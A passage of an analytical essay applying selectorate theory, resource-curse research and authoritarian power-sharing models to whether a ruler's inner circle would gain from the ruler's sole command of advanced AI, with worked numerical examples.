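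This seems a good answer to the finding about the whole period, though it confines the curse to a few decades and mostly to a few regions. It also makes ownership important. In the offshore study, Andersen and colleagues report that national oil companies control about three-quarters of world production, and that governments typically collect around half of any extra income even when foreign firms run the wells. Private companies still earn most of the revenue from advanced AI, much as they did with oil before the nationalisations. If Andersen and Ross are right, the evidence from oil will apply more strongly as governments take a larger share of AI companies' profits.

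Haber and Menaldo's criticism doesn't undermine the offshore study in the same way, because that study measures how deposits respond when the price of oil suddenly changes. A country's earlier history can't easily explain why its deposits jump in the same quarter as the oil price.

### Dictatorships that made their countries richer

China is a poor fit for the simplest version of the selectorate prediction. Voters have never chosen its leader, and the Communist Party's Central Committee has only about 200 full members. Yet since the late 1970s its government has presided over one of the broadest improvements in living standards in history, with higher incomes and better roads, schools and health. South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly, and fairly equally, under dictators. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines selectorate theory through East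 Asian states of this kind.

The theory's explanation is that leaders with small coalitions can still find public goods worthwhile if they have no free resources, because healthier and better educated people produce more income to tax. South Korea and Taiwan had almost no oil, and China had far too little for its population. A Chinese official who wanted more money to distribute therefore had good reason to let farmers and factories prosper first. Growth also created many private goods that officials could steer to friends, including land deals, bank loans and permits.

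But Chinese leaders may have had other reasons. They had seen mass protests in 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union two years later, so they may have wanted growth to keep people content. South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile neighbours and needed loyal soldiers. A desire for national greatness could also have been enough to make leaders pursue growth. Growth followed in each case, so we can't tell from it which motive mattered.

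The size of China's coalition is uncertain. The Central Committee formally elects the top leadership, but a group as small as seven may actually decide, and the party has around 100 million members whose cooperation is useful. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) apply the theory to communist regimes that survived and others that collapsed. If researchers can choose any number between seven and 100 million for China, the theory can explain almost anything China does.

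The tax explanation is the least reassuring of these for AI, because it stops applying to people whose work machines can do. Roads, power stations and reliable courts for investors would still pay for themselves, since automated firms would use them, but the ruler would need other reasons to fund clinics and schools.

### Paying citizens who pay no taxes

The Gulf monarchies give some idea of what those other motives can lead rulers to provide. According to Andersen and colleagues, oil and gas rents averaged 50 percent of Kuwait's GDP over the years they studied, so its rulers have had little need to tax their citizens' work. Yet Kuwaitis receive free health care and education, cheap electricity and help with housing, and most working citizens have government jobs.

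This generosity is hard to explain if rulers with small coalitions and easy money care only about a few supporters. Fear of unrest explains some of it. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced large new spending on housing, salaries and benefits. His government also banned demonstrations, which made it harder for people to organise. Kuwait has also had an elected parliament for much of its history, which could press the ruling family for more.

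Numbers matter as well. There are few citizens and a great deal of oil, so even lavish benefits leave plenty for the ruling families.

Gulf benefits, however, are closer to a very large club good than to a public good, because people can be excluded from them. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners outnumber citizens, and most foreigners don't receive the benefits. Governments can also dismiss a public employee or revoke a critic's citizenship. A ruler can therefore reward a whole nation and still punish individual citizens.

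### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil and gas rents averaged 12 percent of GDP in the same data. The government puts its petroleum revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and each year it spends roughly the fund's expected return through the ordinary budget. Parliament decides how to spend that money, so most of it reaches people as public services. Alaska's fund is known for paying residents an equal dividend.

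Both places had competitive elections and working courts before the oil money arrived. This fits Andersen and colleagues' finding that windfalls end up offshore only when checks on rulers are weak, so a country without such checks can't expect the same results from copying the fund. Elections don't guarantee good results either. Venezuela, where petroleum rents averaged 30 percent of GDP, held competitive elections for decades before its government dismantled most of the checks on its power.

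Even Alaska's dividend was easier to cut than many residents had assumed. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of it because the state was short of money, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to pay larger dividends. Citizens of a country with a small coalition, unable to elect someone who would restore their money, would have had to rely on the ruler's fear of them.

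### Spending a windfall and gambling for one

Nearly all of this research studies what rulers do after a windfall arrives. A ruler who discovers oil, or benefits from a jump in its price, doesn't have to give up a safe share to get the money. How they spend it is some evidence of how much rulers value private gains, but it doesn't show what they would risk for more.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 comes closer. Saddam Hussein, who depended on his kinsmen and the Republican Guard, had run up huge debts in a war with Iran and wanted money and debt relief from Kuwait. Talks in Jeddah broke down on 1 August, and Iraqi troops crossed the border the next day. If the invasion had succeeded, Hussein would have controlled one of the world's largest oil reserves. Instead, an American-led coalition drove his army out. The Republican Guard crushed the uprisings that followed, and Hussein stayed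 in power until 2003, while Iraqis suffered years of sanctions.

Hussein's choice is what one would expect from a ruler with a small coalition and a high political bias, who could keep his office after a failed bid while others bore most of the losses. But accounts of the talks differ about what Kuwait offered. If the offer was trivial or insulting, his choice is weak evidence of how he would have treated a good one.

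Rulers with small coalitions have also accepted equal shares. For decades, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have equally split the oil from a zone on their border, even though Saudi Arabia is far larger and better armed. A dispute stopped production for several years in the 2010s, and the two governments negotiated a settlement. Such arrangements attract much less attention than wars, so a list of famous cases will make rulers look more willing to gamble than they are.

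Saudi Arabia could accept an equal split of the oil from one border zone partly because Kuwait's half would never allow it to dominate Saudi Arabia. If the United States and China shared advanced AI equally, neither could be as sure that the other would be unable to dominate it.

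## Whether the inner circle gains from a ruler's personal command of AI

A ruler's own allies also have to worry about being dominated. Generals and ministers can share the rents from winning the AI race, but the ruler can keep sole command of the winning AI systems and exclude them as easily as anyone else. The ruler might then no longer need the people who helped win the race.

The earlier calculations assumed that supporters would stay in the coalition and collect their rewards, but whether they stay depends on who controls the AI systems.

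### When a smaller circle suits its members

In the selectorate model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, members of a small ruling coalition want to keep it small, but they may gain from enlarging it if it is already large.

Suppose a ruler has revenue of $1 billion, a selectorate of 1 million people, and supporters with patience (δ) of 0.9. The supporters receive only private goods, and four times the money brings them twice the benefit.

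| Supporters the ruler needs | Total the ruler spends on them | Amount each receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.0 million | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $12.1 million | $121 |
| 370,000 | $22.5 million | $61 |
| 500,000 | $33.1 million | $66 |

Each supporter's reward falls as the coalition grows to about 37 percent of the selectorate, then rises slightly. That rise would never make up for what members of a circle of 1,000 lost by enlarging it. They would welcome a smaller circle, provided they stayed in it.

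If AI let the ruler manage with 100 supporters instead of 1,000, each of the 100 would receive about $100,000. But if the ruler chose them at random and the other 900 got nothing, the average payment across the original 1,000 would still be $10,000. With these preferences, a supporter would want the change only if their chance of staying were at least 32 percent, and only 10 percent can stay. The change could still be popular if enough supporters overestimated their chances.

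### Whether insecurity raises supporters' pay

In the standard selectorate model, the ruler's current supporters know that they will keep their places. Real rulers vary in how secure their supporters are. Hu Jintao left the top of China's Communist Party largely intact, while Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has sent many senior officials to prison. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Tamar Zeilberger asks what happens when supporters are as unsure of their places under the ruler as they would be under a challenger. The ruler then loses the usual advantage and has to match the challenger's whole offer.

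In Zeilberger's numerical example, a ruler needs 300 supporters in a population of 10,000. If the supporters feel secure, the ruler provides 352 units of public goods, gives each supporter 43 units of private goods, and keeps a surplus of 20,780. If they are equally unsure under both leaders, the amounts rise to 602 and 52, and the ruler keeps nothing. (The figures only work if the discount factor is 0.5 and the tax rate 0.55, the reverse of what the paper states.)

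Zeilberger infers that supporters who expect to survive a purge may have reason to allow it, or even to stir up instability themselves. This gain does not apply in every case. The table extends the simplified model to cases between the two extremes. In that model, supporters get only private goods and value them in proportion to the amount. The table assumes a patience of 0.9 and a coalition that is a tiny part of the selectorate.

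| Supporter's chance of having a place in each later round | Share of revenue the ruler must spend |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |

The higher pay only compensates the average supporter for the risk, since the ruler just has to match what defecting is worth. Supporters with private reasons to feel safe do gain. When everyone else faces a 50 percent risk, they receive nearly twice the usual pay without bearing that risk.

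The historical support is mixed. Zeilberger notes that corruption was widespread in purge-prone regimes, as one would expect if rulers had to give nervous supporters more private goods. But the model also predicts more public goods, which few people would expect to find under Stalin or Idi Amin.

For AI, the larger problem is that rulers pay nervous supporters more only because those supporters could defect. If AI systems that obeyed the ruler removed that threat, the supporters would still be insecure, but the ruler would no longer need to pay them much.

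The inner circle could try to sell its power before losing it. In the simplified model, a ruler with revenue of $1 billion pays a small circle about $100 million a year. With patience of 0.9, losing all later payments would cost the circle the equivalent of $900 million today, almost exactly what the ruler has left this year after paying them. So the ruler could afford to buy them out, but a ruler with undisputed command of the state could also take the money back next year.

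### Money without power

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power. Under their definition, a ruler shares power only if a deal to share spoils also gives the other side some way to punish the ruler for breaking it. Payments in the selectorate model don't qualify, because receiving one this year gives a supporter no leverage over the ruler next year. They say the same of public sector jobs in Saudi Arabia, which citizens receive in return for staying out of politics.

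Supporters can protect a deal through institutions, such as a party body that controls the agenda, or through force, such as troops who answer to them. If institutions are weak, a promise to respect them offers little protection, so supporters need force. But troops who can defend a minister's privileges can also overthrow the ruler. Meng and colleagues therefore expect a ruler to share power only if supporters could punish a refusal, would not use their new power to attack the ruler, and would leave the ruler enough to make the deal acceptable.

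By this standard, a tenth of the profits from a national AI company is a spoil, while a key that the company's best model needs to run gives its holder power, as long as the ruler can't make the model run without that key.

### How allies restrain a ruler

Allies have often been able to punish rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik finds that regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed far fewer.

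The theory behind the book comes from Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A dictator keeps looking for ways to take power from the coalition, which tries to deter this by threatening a coup. The threat is credible in a *contested* dictatorship but no longer credible in an *established* one, because the ruler has accumulated so much power. Allies can't see everything the ruler does and could die if a coup fails, so they may tolerate a series of small power grabs until they can't resist.

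Formal bodies that meet regularly can help allies notice a power grab early, but this is useful only while the allies can still respond. AI could make a grab harder to notice, because a general can count a rival's tanks but can't tell from outside a data centre whose instructions its models follow.

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why members of a ruling group might protect one another even if none of them can make a binding promise. Suppose a ruler has 5 units of power and two allies have 4 and 3. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the pair would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker member of any plot therefore has a reason to refuse, and all three survive.

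If AI raises the ruler's power from 5 to 8, the ruler can defeat both allies together, and this protection disappears. The allies would be wise to object before the upgrade. But the ally with 3 units still has to worry about being alone with the ally who has 4.

Three allies with 3, 4 and 5 units are better placed, because together they could remove a ruler with 10, and none of them could then overpower the other two. They could no longer remove a ruler whose total rose above 12.

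The model assumes that everyone knows one another's strength, which is hard to judge when it lies in software. Real groups also differ in how well they protect their members. After Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues arrested and executed the feared security chief Lavrentiy Beria, but they spared those who lost later power struggles, such as Vyacheslav Molotov. Members of the Derg, Ethiopia's ruling council in the 1970s, jailed or killed one another in factional struggles, and Zeilberger reports that nearly all its chief founders had fallen by the end of the decade.

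### If supporters share control of the systems

Supporters share control of AI if, for example, several people must approve sensitive uses, or separate institutions run AI systems of similar strength. They can then defend their share of whatever the country gains.

This makes a bid for dominance more attractive to them. In the earlier illustration, a settlement raises everyone's income from 1 to 10, while victory brings rents of 10 million. If 200 supporters could claim all the rents, each would get 50,000, and even a cautious supporter would prefer a bid with a 50% chance of success to the settlement.

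But supporters with that much leverage could claim some of the settlement too. If their utility is logarithmic, an extra 214 each would make the settlement as good for them as the bid. That is about 43,000 in total, less than 0.005 percent of the 900 million that the settlement adds to the country's income. Supporters who don't mind risk would want about 25,000 each, still less than 0.6 percent of that gain.

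A circle that shares control should therefore favour a guaranteed share if it can divert even a small part of the proceeds. It has reason to prefer the bid if nobody can divert any of the settlement and the odds of victory are good. It should also consider whether shared control would survive the attempt. Requiring five signatures is sensible in peacetime, but a ruler in a crisis will say there is no time to collect them, and may not restore the rule afterwards.

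### If the ruler alone controls the systems

Supporters without control can't be sure of receiving anything after a victory. The next table again uses a circle of 200, rents of 10 million and logarithmic utility. It shows how likely supporters must be to keep their places after a victory if the bid is to be worth as much to them as the settlement. A failed bid leaves a supporter's income at 1.

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Chance of keeping a place needed if losing it leaves an income of 1 | Chance needed if losing it leaves 0.1 |
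|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 76% |
| 50% | 43% | 53% |
| 100% | 21% | 35% |

Even if victory is certain, supporters who expect the ruler to discard most of them do better under the settlement. If the ruler kept only 20 of the 200 and divided all the rents among those 20, each would receive 500,000. A supporter with a one in ten chance of being kept should still prefer the settlement.

A ruler with sole command of AI could also withhold the proceeds of a settlement, so supporters aren't safe in either case. But a settlement leaves a powerful rival in place, so the ruler has more use for competent commanders and engineers than after a decisive victory, when no foreign enemy would remain. Supporters should favour the settlement's guaranteed share, especially if it includes assets that the ruler can't easily seize.

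The ruler might offer to program the systems to protect named supporters forever. That would reassure those supporters only if the ruler couldn't reprogram the systems later, but then the ruler wouldn't have sole command.

Once the ruler has complete command of AI, though, supporters' preferences may hardly matter, so they need to press for a settlement while they can still obstruct the ruler.

### If control is still contested

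While control of AI at home is undecided, supporters have to consider how each option would affect the struggle for it. A bid for dominance gives the ruler reasons to centralise command, keep projects secret and treat objections as disloyalty. A settlement that required foreign inspectors to know where the advanced chips are and what they are used for would make it harder for the ruler to hide a private system from the generals.

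But the money from a settlement could help the ruler replace them with new allies, as Xi may be starting to do with the AI executives Kaire describes. Kaire suspects that China will fit the pattern seen in other autocracies, though nobody yet knows how far the change has gone.

Kaire argues that a leader must appease established elites only if they are strong enough to stage a coup. Mexico's presidents appeased such elites during economic reform by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. So the longer China's established elites wait to see what happens to the new AI executives, the less they may be able to demand.

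Supporters in a contested regime should therefore favour a guaranteed share paid through institutions they control. They would find a settlement much less attractive if the money went into the ruler's personal fund. A faction that expected to capture the AI systems itself might prefer a bid for dominance. So might new allies who owe their careers to the ruler, since they would probably run the industries that dominance created. But their positions would be less secure than they may think, because the ruler could replace them with other appointees.

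### Why supporters might go along anyway

Supporters may be unable to stop the ruler even if they know they would be better off doing so. Suppose ten commanders control the army and a coup needs six of them. If each of the other nine has an independent 50 percent chance of joining, a commander who joins has a 50 percent chance of success. If they each have a 30 percent chance of joining, the chance of success falls to about 10 percent. A little more fear can therefore make a coup look hopeless, and AI surveillance could cause that fear by making it risky even to ask a colleague about joining.

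Supporters may also expect to be among those the ruler keeps, and some will be right. A relative or an engineer with rare skills may have a much better chance of being kept than the average member, and could rationally support a bid that ruins the rest. A ruler can encourage this expectation by privately promising each supporter that only the others will be removed.

However, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) gives one reason loyalty might not keep the inner circle safe. An AI system that predicts threats needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold leads the ruler to punish innocent people, and a high one leaves real plotters undetected. According to the article, this is why China swings between tightening and abrupt loosening.

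A system that looks for plotters can flag far more loyal officials than disloyal ones. If 10 out of 10,000 officials are plotting, and the system catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, the ruler gets a list of about 109 names, of whom about 100 are loyal. A more accurate system would shorten the list. Until then, the ruler must either purge about 100 loyal officials to catch nine plotters or trust somebody to tell them apart.
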